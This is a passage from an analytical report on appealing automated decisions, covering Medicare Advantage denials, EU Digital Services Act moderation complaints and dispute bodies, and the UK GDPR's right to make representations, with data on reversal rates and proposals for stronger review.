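People who appeal also differ from those who don't. Patients with strong evidence have more reason to appeal, and doctors with limited time will probably help with the cases most likely to succeed. Some of the high success rate may therefore come from who appeals, and that part would remain even if the appeal reviewers were no better than the first ones. The national figures can't separate this effect from the effects of new evidence and a new reviewer.

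### A reversal rate is not an error rate

Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, explains that the lawsuit's 90% figure for nH Predict is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. Reports that the software has a "90% error rate" misread this figure, which excludes denials that patients accepted and cases in which the software forecast enough care.

If every appeal of a 2023 denial reached the right answer, the 307,200 overturned denials were wrong and the other 76,800 appealed denials were right. The table combines this assumption with three guesses about the 2,816,000 denials that nobody appealed.

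| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All denials that were wrong | Wrong denials that appeals corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 12% |
| 20% | 27% | 35% |
| 5% | 14% | 69% |

Patients win 80% of appeals in every row, yet the share of denials that were wrong ranges from 14% to 80%. The last row would mean that appeals correct most mistakes, while the first would mean that they miss nearly all of them. (The first row gives 12% instead of 9.6% because it assumes that every wrongly denied patient who appeals will win.)

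The true figure is probably between those in the first and last rows. Some people accept a denial because their case is weak, but others because they are very ill or the bill is too small to fight over. A regulator could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

A successful appeal does not prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. If a clinic forgot to send a scan, refusing the request may have been reasonable until the scan arrived. The patient still needed the appeal, but a better reviewer would not have prevented the denial.

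### Rules that require a clinician to decide

Federal rules in force since 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity by each patient's circumstances. The federal agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that insurers may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but can't end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

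Some states have gone further for the plans they regulate. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also bars decisions that rest solely on data about groups of patients. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgement.

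Arizona's wording rules out the kind of batch approval that former Cigna doctors described. A law that only required a clinician to make the decision would not rule it out, because a doctor signed every PxDx denial. Such a law would also have changed little at naviHealth, where doctors already had the final say and the case managers who prepared their files were the ones under pressure. State laws have limited reach too, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

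Financial incentives can persist even where the rules require a clinician to make the decision. Medicare's WISeR pilot, due to start in six states in January 2026, was designed to have technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives reviewers job protection, which deals more directly with the pressure that Lynch described.

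## Complaints about removed posts and suspended accounts in the European Union

Few Medicare Advantage patients appeal a denial, but most who appeal win. By contrast, social media users in the European Union contest millions of decisions, and EU law requires the largest platforms to publish how many of these complaints succeed. The law also lets users take a dispute to an independent body, so outsiders can compare that body's decisions with the platform's own reviews.

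### From a removed post to an independent decision

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets out the steps:

1. The platform sends the user a statement of reasons, which must explain what it did and why, and whether it used automated means (Article 17). Platforms also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database.
2. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge (Article 20). Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.
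3. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. It must explain its answer and tell the user about the independent dispute bodies.
4. The user can take the dispute to a body certified by a national regulator (Article 21), with or without complaining to the platform first. The platform must engage in good faith but need not follow the body's decision.

The DSA lets software remove a post without human involvement, but Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. Platforms may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means", according to the article's text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Supervision could mean reading every complaint or overseeing software that proposes most of the answers. The word "solely" in the GDPR leaves the same doubt.

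### Decisions, complaints and reversals

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The table shows EU figures for January to June 2025 from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and its parallel report on Instagram (2025).

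| | Decisions | Automated | Complaints per 100 decisions | Complaints that succeeded | Decisions reversed after a complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, posts removed | 23.8 million | 81% | 9 | 35% | 3.3% |
| Facebook, accounts closed | 108.7 million | 97% | 3 | 23% | 0.8% |
| Instagram, posts removed | 14.3 million | 86% | 10 | 37% | 3.9% |
| Instagram, accounts closed | 43.7 million | 92% | 27 | 39% | 10.5% |

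The percentages are approximate, because some complaints concern decisions from an earlier period.

Facebook's low challenge rate for closed accounts is misleading because Meta closed 98% of them for "account integrity", a category that presumably consists largely of fake accounts, whose owners have little reason to complain. Among the other 2.4 million closures, users filed about 40 complaints for every 100, and Meta restored roughly one in eight of these accounts. A platform that blocks more bots will therefore have a lower challenge rate, even if it treats real people no better.

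TikTok automates more of its decisions. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's independent compilation of platforms' reports, covers complaints in the previous six months. TikTok handled 15.4 million and reversed its decision in 46.2% of them, or about 7.1 million cases. YouTube handled 7.0 million and reversed its decision in 9.6%.

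TikTok also reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in those six months were confirmed as correct, Social Media Today notes. Users contest only a small share of decisions, so this figure can be compatible with a 46% reversal rate. The 7.1 million reversals are about 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative. But an error rate of 2.4% across those actions would mean about 6.2 million mistakes, fewer than the number of reversals. The figures probably cover different sets of decisions, or TikTok does not count every reversal as a mistake.

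The recorded number of decisions depends on the source. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight platforms' reports for July to December 2025 with the Commission's database of statements of reasons. The database held 169.2 million of TikTok's own-initiative actions, about 90 million fewer than TikTok reported. In the database, 91% of TikTok's statements were marked as fully automated but none of Facebook's or Instagram's were, although Meta's reports describe extensive automation. The platforms had just started using a standard template, but they interpreted terms such as "automated" differently.

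### Does automation explain the reversals?

The success of a complaint seems to depend at least as much on the subject of the post as on whether software or a person removed it. On Facebook, 55% of complaints about posts removed for nudity succeeded, compared with 12% for hateful conduct. Software made 94% of the nudity removals and 49% of the hateful conduct removals. On Instagram, software made 89% of the hateful conduct removals, yet only 16% of complaints about them succeeded. It may be easier to see that a photo contains no nudity than to agree on whether a joke is hateful.

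Meta also reports, by language, how often it later restored Facebook posts that software had removed. The rate ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with Italian at 23.1% and Romanian at 6.0%. Meta describes the rate as only a rough guide to accuracy, because it restores some posts that were removed correctly and never restores some that were removed by mistake. The rate also depends on how many people complain. Meta says its engineers may investigate if appeals against a tool's decisions look abnormal, which could help users who never complained.

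### How closely do staff examine a complaint?

No large platform appears to publish how long its reviewers spend on a complaint, or whether they see the original automated result before deciding. Cigna's batches of denials and the Spanish experiment on judging guilt showed that both matter.

The closest published figure to the time reviewers spend on a complaint is Meta's median time to decide one, which was 0.9 hours (54 minutes) for Facebook and Instagram combined. This includes time in a queue, so the review itself took less than an hour for at least half of the complaints and may have taken only seconds.

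The number of staff gives another rough limit on how much human review was possible. Meta listed about 12,500 reviewers who work in EU languages or on material such as nudity that needs no language skills, though it may have counted some of them twice. The four kinds of decision in the table led to 19.4 million complaints. If each reviewer had spent 1,000 hours on these complaints in the half-year, they would have had about 39 minutes for each one. Reviewers also check new posts, and many cover other parts of the world, but a tenth of that time would still allow about four minutes per complaint. Real human review was therefore possible, unlike at the pace Cigna's doctors kept, but these figures don't show whether it happened.

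The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or to supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, new evidence can't explain most of Meta's reversals, though it might explain most reversals in health insurance appeals. Meta's reviewers must then have restored many posts with little more to go on than the post itself, which suggests that the first decisions were wrong on the information already available.

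Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily suspend processing complaints from people who frequently make clearly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. YouTube also had one of the lowest reversal rates. Its users may send more baseless complaints, or its reviewers may dismiss complaints more readily, and the published totals fit either explanation.

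### Winning on the merits and winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, is free for users and covers six platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed post and checks whether the platform's decision followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If the platform does not supply the post within 30 days, the centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour without examining the case. If the dispute is about a post the platform left up, the centre can sometimes review the post through the link the user supplied.

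Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It ruled against the platform in 88% of them, but most of those rulings were default decisions.

| Dispute | Decided on the merits | Platform overturned on the merits | Decided by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Reported post left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
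| Account suspended | Under 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

People with suspended accounts were the least likely to get an independent review. The centre asks platforms for the last post that allegedly broke the rules, but they often say they can't find it or send unhelpful material, such as the user's profile description. These users formally win their complaints, but no independent reviewer has examined whether the suspension was justified.

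In Maynard's compilation, the largest platforms reported losing 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025. Defaults probably explain much of this figure. The total does not separate them from decisions on the merits, and the centre's own rate falls from 88% to 59% when they are excluded. Maynard suggests two other explanations: stronger cases may reach the dispute bodies, or platforms may judge themselves too generously.

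Other totals are closer to the centre's rate on the merits. The European Commission reports that dispute bodies overturned 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. For Facebook alone, Meta reports 295 reversals in 491 decisions, or 60%. Neither source gives the number of defaults. The centre's first report, which covers the period up to August 2025, implies a similar rate. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the centre ruled for users in over three-quarters of its decisions, and about two-thirds of those rulings were defaults, so users won roughly 50% of the cases decided on the merits.

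### Internal and independent review compared

Outside reviewers appear much tougher on platforms than the platforms' own reviewers, with an average of 59% against 30% or 40%, but the gap is less consistent across similar disputes. This table compares Meta's results for January to June 2025 with the centre's decisions on the merits for April 2025 to March 2026.

| Dispute | Changed by Meta after a complaint | Overturned by the centre |
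| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, post removed | 35% of 2.25 million | 55% of 341 |
| Instagram, post removed | 37% of 1.49 million | 47% of 167 |
| Facebook, reported post left up | 10% of 1.94 million | 55% of 599 |
| Instagram, reported post left up | 8% of 515,000 | 71% of 770 |

The difference is largest for posts that Meta left up. Many users presumably report posts they merely dislike, whereas campaign groups choose examples they believe break the rules. Three such groups brought more than 1,000 of the 2,907 disputes the centre decided on the merits, and won 68% of them. Without their cases, the centre's overall rate would be about 54%.

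Meta reversed contested nudity removals more often than the centre did, at 55% on Facebook compared with 48% across all the centre's platforms. But for hate speech, Meta reversed 12% on Facebook and the centre overturned 45%, though the centre's figure is based on only 77 cases. Meta's reviewers may be too reluctant to restore posts that their colleagues or software have labelled hateful. They may also apply more detailed internal instructions, in which case they and the centre's reviewers could disagree about what the rule means rather than about the post.

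The comparison shows that some decisions a platform stands by look wrong to an independent reviewer applying the platform's own rules. It can't show how many because, as with insurance appeals, the people who go further are a selected group, and here the group is very small. Platforms received 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 internal complaints they had rejected. Appeals Centre Europe blames the low number partly on platforms that don't clearly tell users about dispute bodies, although the law requires them to.

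In the first half of 2025 Meta rejected about 1.47 million complaints over posts removed from Facebook. If the centre's 55% applied to all of them, some 800,000 rejections would have been mistakes. The true number could be far smaller if only people with very strong cases go to the centre. An independent review of 400 randomly chosen rejected complaints would give the error rate to within about five percentage points.

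### Decisions that platforms need not follow

Platforms do not always act when a dispute body rules for the user on the merits. Meta reported implementing 32% of dispute-body decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025. If that share refers to the 295 decisions against it, Meta acted on about 94. It restored 786,034 posts after internal complaints, so internal review helps far more people, even if independent reviewers are more willing to disagree with the platform.

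Facebook removed an artistic nude by a photographer in Czechia, although the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The photographer took the case to the independent centre in December 2025, which led Meta to restore the picture the following March.

The three campaign groups had less success. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the groups' cases but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The platforms rejected the others or did not reply, so most of the posts that the centre found in breach stayed online.

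## The UK right to make representations

The UK's right to challenge automated decisions covers jobs, loans and benefits, among other areas, but it includes no independent body to decide the case again and no duty to publish results. The EU's rules on social media disputes cover much less, but they let users take a dispute to an independent body and require the largest platforms to publish how many complaints succeed.

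The right comes from Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). On 5 February 2026 they replaced the UK's version of Article 22, which banned significant automated decisions unless the person had consented, a contract made them necessary or a law authorised them. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer can now let software reject most applicants without relying on one of the old exceptions, provided it offers four safeguards. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* says the new rules don't apply to earlier decisions.

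### Which decisions the right covers

Under Article 22A, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. A decision is "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person it concerns. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, and rejecting a job application or freezing a bank account can have a similarly significant one. A film recommendation usually has neither effect.

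Under the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, a reviewer counts as involved only if they act before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. Designing the software or entering the data doesn't count. If a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the HR manager reviews the records before issuing a warning, the manager has made the decision. Article 22A also requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, such as a score that predicts how someone will behave. Reviewers often find such scores hard to question.

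The ICO adds that the software must make a decision, not just apply a simple rule set by a person. A shop's payment system that rejects a certain type of card is applying the shop's rule. By the same reasoning, an employer that automatically turns away drivers without a licence might not have to offer the safeguards, but one that rejects everyone with a "suitability score" below 50 would have to. The boundary is unclear for software that combines dozens of simple rules, because the ICO also says that a system doesn't have to be complex to be covered by the law.

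Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. Software can make a significant decision using such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law.

### The four safeguards and their limits

Article 22C lists the safeguards in four short phrases. The table combines them with the ICO's interpretation.

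| Safeguard | What the organisation must do | What Article 22C does not expressly require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Tell the person about the decision and briefly explain the reasons for it | Disclosing the full scoring formula |
| Representations | Let the person give their view and supply anything the organisation missed | Accepting their arguments, or saying why they failed |
| Human intervention | Have a person review the decision, with the power to change it | A reviewer from another team or organisation |
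| Contest | Provide a way to challenge the decision | An independent appeal, or a pause while the review takes place |

The ICO reads Article 22C as imposing a duty to give reasons, though the article mentions only "information about decisions". The ICO says a privacy notice about how the system generally works isn't enough, because people need to know which parts of their own case affected the result. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the software identified.

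Article 22C doesn't expressly require the organisation to consider what the person says, though the right to make representations would be pointless if nobody had to read them. The ICO's draft guidance says organisations "should" require the reviewer to consider any new evidence. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that in ICO guidance "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks good practice. The draft also uses "should" for the reviewer's training, access to the original data and authority to alter the decision. But it says the organisation "must" ensure that the review could change the result, so a reviewer with no power to change it would not satisfy the law.

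Because software made the original decision, the first human reviewer will always be new to the case. That reviewer could still be the manager who chose the software or set the cut-off score.

### How a rejected applicant would use the right

Suppose Maya applies to be a warehouse supervisor. A chatbot interviews her, software gives her answers 46 out of 100, and the employer automatically rejects everyone below 50. If the process works as the ICO intends, it goes like this:

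1. On 2 March the employer emails Maya to say that software rejected her, mainly because she had too little experience of leading a team. The email explains how she can respond.
2. Maya sees that the software has overlooked two years in which she ran a night shift. On 4 March she sends the employer a reference from that job and asks for a human review.
3. A trained member of staff reads her interview, the software's result and the reference.
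4. The employer replies without undue delay, and by 4 April at the latest. If the request is complex, it can extend the deadline to 4 June, but it must tell Maya why by 4 April.
5. The employer either invites Maya to the next stage or confirms the rejection. If she is still dissatisfied, she can complain to the ICO or go to court.

The employer could meet every deadline and still review Maya's case too late. If it interviews the other candidates on 20 March and appoints one the following week, a reviewer who agrees with her on 3 April will have no job to offer her. Article 22C doesn't require the employer to keep the vacancy open.

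The process can also fail much earlier. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, a chapter of its report on recruitment, describes an employer that used a chatbot to interview candidates and decide who went through. The employer's emails told candidates about their right to human intervention, but it had no method for handling requests. Another employer had an online form for contesting decisions, but described it only in a privacy notice, which it didn't point out to candidates during recruitment.

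A complaint to the ICO might not help Maya quickly either. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and called its new way of sorting them a "digital bin". The ICO can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a fine would not get Maya an interview.

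### What the regulator found among recruiters

*Recruitment rewired* uses evidence that the ICO gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many of the employers thought their staff made recruitment decisions when software was probably making them, so they had not set up the safeguards for automated decisions.

The ICO did not see widespread evidence that candidates could make representations, obtain human intervention or contest a decision. Two employers offered human review of recruitment decisions, but as a general way to settle disputes rather than as a legal right. *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, another chapter of the ICO's report, is more positive, finding that "many employers" had standard procedures for contesting decisions. The findings may differ because an ordinary complaints procedure might let candidates contest a rejection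 without telling them that software was responsible for it.

Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely query or contest the result. The ICO's evidence doesn't show why. Some candidates may have accepted the result, but others can't have known that software had rejected them, because employers often didn't tell them.

The employers volunteered to take part, so they may have been more careful than average, and the ICO did not audit them. Most discussions took place under the old Article 22, so they don't show how well recruiters follow the new rules. But the ICO considers the old and new safeguards broadly equivalent, so an employer that ignored the old ones would have had to change its process by February.

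The problem extends beyond those employers. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

The ICO has not yet published its final guidance. Its consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the final version was due that summer. The ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in preparation, now gives the publication date as winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as "forthcoming".

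The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Arnold & Porter expect in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, unlike ordinary guidance, so it could make some of the draft's recommendations a standard, and employers would have to explain why they didn't follow it.

### The gap when a person takes part

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, points out that human review has two roles in data protection law. It is one of the safeguards for automated decisions, and it also determines whether a decision counts as automated. An organisation that has a person meaningfully review a case before the decision therefore doesn't have to offer a review afterwards.

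This makes sense if a reviewer protects people as well as the safeguards do. But someone can take a real part in a decision and still be strongly influenced by the software. In the Spanish experiment on judging guilt, people who had read the witness statements and formed their own view often moved towards the AI's wrong answer once they saw it. If a recruiter did the same with her application, Maya would have no right under Article 22C to learn about the score or respond to it.

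If the recruiter only clicked "confirm", Maya would have the right to make representations, but she would struggle to prove it. The employer decides first whether its own reviewer was meaningfully involved, and the evidence is in the employer's logs. Three Uber drivers had to appeal before a court found that the company had not shown enough human involvement, and few people would go to court over one job application.

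People in this position still have other rights, such as the right to ask for a copy of their personal data, which might include a score. But they would have to suspect that software was involved, and the request doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

The same gap affects public bodies. The Home Office says its staff decide whether to act on IPIC's recommendations. If the staff's involvement is meaningful, the people concerned have no right to make representations under Article 22C.

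### Can the duty to inquire help?

Public bodies must also follow the rules that courts have developed for official decisions. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that one of these rules, the duty to inquire, should apply when officials rely on AI recommendations.

The duty comes from a dispute in the 1970s over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools, which left little time to choose pupils for the coming year. The education secretary thought this unreasonable, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to follow the previous council's plan to replace the grammar schools. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer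 it. The minister failed on the second point because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection process without the teachers.

Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation needs information about the tool as well as the person. If a council used software to recommend which families should get priority for housing, an officer could read a family's whole file and still not know that nobody had tested the software on families like theirs. On Huq's argument, the council might have acted unlawfully if it relied on the recommendation without finding out whether the software suited the task.

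This would fill part of the gap, because the duty applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. It would also address a weakness that a single caseworker can't fix. In Poland, for example, clerks could correct individual profiles, but only the ministry could have found out whether its formula measured people's chances of getting work.

But the duty is easy to satisfy. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court explained that public bodies mainly decide for themselves how much to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. A council that never asked about its software's accuracy might lose, but one that had read a mediocre test report would probably win, even if a better test would have been sensible.

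Huq notes that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can work, because the more an authority relies on a tool, the more essential information about its reliability becomes. This may be right in principle, but it leaves a lot to the judge in each case.

The duty also doesn't bind private employers, so it would not help Maya. Someone affected by a public body's decision would have to learn that the body had used a tool and then bring a court case, usually within three months. If they won, the court would normally tell the body to decide again, and it could lawfully reach the same result after making better inquiries.

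### Missing results and a comparison with disability benefits

Articles 22A to 22D do not require organisations to publish how many people make representations or how many succeed. The ICO asks organisations to monitor the results of human reviews, but only for their own use. There appear to be no national figures on the challenge rate or the reversal rate.

Disability benefits provide a rough comparison. People who disagree with a decision about Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability, must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider. If that fails, they can appeal to an independent tribunal. According to official statistics from the mid-2020s, the department changed about a quarter of the awards it reconsidered, and tribunals found for the claimant in about two-thirds of the appeals they decided at a hearing.

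Most of these cases began with a human decision-maker, so the figures don't measure how staff treat software, but they show that internal and independent reviews can produce very different results. Independence alone doesn't explain the gap, because tribunals see only people who persist after an unsuccessful internal review, and claimants can answer the tribunal's questions in person and often bring new medical evidence. The right to make representations under Article 22C guarantees only something like the internal review, carried out by the organisation that made the decision.

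### Why representations may change little

An organisation that reviews its own decisions has reasons to uphold them. Changing one means admitting a mistake, and may mean paying a claim or reopening recruitment. Article 22C doesn't protect reviewers from targets like those at naviHealth, where case managers risked their jobs if they departed too far from the software's forecasts.

The reviewer may also have nothing to consider beyond the interview that the software scored, for example if Maya says only that 46 is too low. People in the Swiss experiment had only the information the algorithm had used, and their adjustments made its predictions slightly worse.

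Maya will find it hard to offer something better unless she knows how the software reached its result. She needs a specific point to answer, such as "too little experience of leading a team", rather than "not a strong match for the role". The reviewer may not know the reasons for the score either, particularly if the employer bought the software from another company.

A reviewer might correct Maya's record and run the software again, but this would help only if the software could use the missing information. Polish job centres had this problem with homelessness, which wasn't among the answers their questionnaire allowed. In such cases, the reviewer must be willing to decide without the score rather than just update it.

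A decision made with a tested tool is also harder to challenge, because the reviewer has good reason to think the tool is right. Suppose that 90% of a tool's rejections are correct, so the odds that a particular rejection is wrong are 1 to 9. The applicant then sends a plausible letter, of a kind that wrongly rejected people are four times as likely to send as correctly rejected people. The odds rise to 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance that the rejection was wrong. A reviewer who changes only decisions that are probably wrong would uphold it. If the applicant instead sent stronger evidence, such as a document that contradicts the software's data, and this was 20 times as likely to come from someone wrongly rejected, the chance would rise to 69% and the reviewer should change the decision.

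Almost a third of the people who sent the weaker letter were wrongly rejected, and all of them lose their challenges even though the reviewer in this example is neither lazy nor biased. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that a pattern that holds for much of the population may not hold for an individual, and that predictions always have a margin of error. A reviewer may therefore want to act even when the chance of error is below 50%, at least when the remedy is as easy to provide as another interview.

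### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms and argued that they depend on people recognising when an algorithm is wrong, which people generally can't do. If he is right, requiring human oversight can do more harm than good by creating what he calls a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a tool that it would otherwise have rejected as too risky, because it can say that a person checks the results. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the employee who approved the decision.

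He proposes moving the main check from the individual case to the institution, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all for that decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that that kind of oversight works. Second, the public could examine these justifications, and the agency could not use the tool until the justifications had been approved through a democratic process.

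Under this system, the Home Office would have had to test how caseworkers respond to wrong recommendations before introducing IPIC. ICE would have needed approval before using a tool whose accuracy it had not measured, and presumably again before removing release as a possible recommendation.

The February 2026 changes do almost the opposite, making it easier to use software for significant decisions and relying more on what happens after someone objects. The UK requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, but these assessments don't need public approval.

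Green's argument is strongest when staff have only the information the software used. It applies less well to representations, because the affected person often has information that neither the software nor the reviewer had. His remedy, a public process for every tool, would also be slow, and officials could approve a tool based on evidence that later turns out to be wrong. Institutional review could prevent many bad decisions, but even a well-chosen tool will make mistakes about some people, and someone in Maya's position would still need a way to object and get the mistake corrected.

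### What the right can still achieve

The strongest argument for representations is that they can correct wrong information. A reviewer who sees a reference proving that Maya ran a night shift only needs to compare it with the data and have the authority to act. The reviewer doesn't need to understand the algorithm or have better judgement than it. Appeals in American health insurance seem to work partly this way, since doctors can send notes the insurer never had.

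Software can also be unreliable in ways that a second look would reveal. In tests of two recruitment platforms for Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI scored higher than ones written by people, even though they left out obvious information. An applicant rejected by a narrow margin might have passed on another day. A single applicant couldn't detect this, but an employer that rescored contested CVs would soon notice.

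Complaints can also help people who did not complain. If 15 applicants report that the software missed experience described as "shift lead", the employer can search for everyone else who used the phrase. An employer that handles each complaint separately will correct those 15 applications but leave the fault in the software.

People may also value being heard even when they lose. Listening to them shows that their account matters, and an explanation can help them understand a result or decide not to pursue a hopeless case. These benefits are a reason to have the right even if representations rarely change decisions. But they are a poor defence of a process in which nobody seriously considers what people say, because it misleads people into thinking they have been heard.

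The right might make organisations more careful before they decide, because handling each objection takes time. The effect is probably small if few people object. If an employer automatically rejects 10,000 applicants, 1% of them object, and each review takes half an hour of a manager's time at £20 an hour, the reviews cost £1,000, or 10p per rejection. Avoiding that cost wouldn't justify spending much on extra care. Cigna likewise expected few patients to appeal. A large fine or a group of similar claims should deter careless use of automated decisions more than the reviews do, if organisations think either is likely.

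### Proposals for a stronger right

An independent reviewer would be under less pressure to defend the original decision. The benefit tribunals and the EU's dispute bodies disagree with the first organisation often enough to suggest that independence matters. But an independent review doesn't help if the organisation can ignore the result, as platforms often do in the EU. It also costs more, and a slow one would be of little use to someone applying for a job that will be filled within weeks. Independent review seems better suited to decisions with lasting consequences, such as those on benefits, credit and immigration.

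*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that gaps between existing regulators leave some people harmed by AI without redress, and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. A regulator could investigate faults affecting thousands of people but would not necessarily review individual cases, so it would complement an independent reviewer rather than replace one.

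A cheaper option is to have someone decide the case afresh without seeing the score. In the Spanish experiments, making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer lost most of its benefit once people saw that answer. The fresh decision should therefore be final, or the case should go to a third person if that decision differs from the software's result.

Doing this only for applicants who object would keep much of the benefit of automation that would be lost by doing it for everyone. In the earlier example, half an hour for each of the 100 people who objected comes to 50 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all 10,000 applicants.

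A fresh decision is harder to make in hiring because the result depends on who else applied. A reviewer who reads only Maya's application can't tell whether she was better than the people who got interviews. The employer could mix her application with four others that scored close to the cut-off, without saying which one had led to the review. That would raise the total review time to 250 hours, still a twentieth of the time needed to review everyone. The reviewer would also need to see her new evidence in a form that didn't reveal who had complained.

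If the tool has proved more accurate than the staff, reviewers who ignore it and decide afresh lose useful information and would reverse some correct decisions. An organisation could limit this by using fresh decisions only where the person has supplied a relevant fact that the tool did not use. In those cases, the tool's average accuracy is a weaker reason for following it.

Publishing override rates would at least reveal which organisations' staff never change a decision. But the rate counts random overrides the same as careful ones, and staff who knew that a regulator was watching it could change a few harmless decisions to improve it. It would be more useful to publish how many people received an automated decision, how many objected and how many won, along with the results of an independent check on a random sample of uncontested decisions. The check matters most because only it would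 show how many mistakes went unchallenged.

Ministers could make some of these changes without a new Act. If Parliament approves, Article 22D lets them add safeguards by regulation or specify how and when organisations must provide the existing ones. For instance, they could require a reviewer who has not seen the score, or a reply before an employer fills the job. The article also lets them define what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could rule out review by a manager who only clicks "confirm". They could also declare that such a review is enough, which would take the right to make representations away from everyone the manager rejects.
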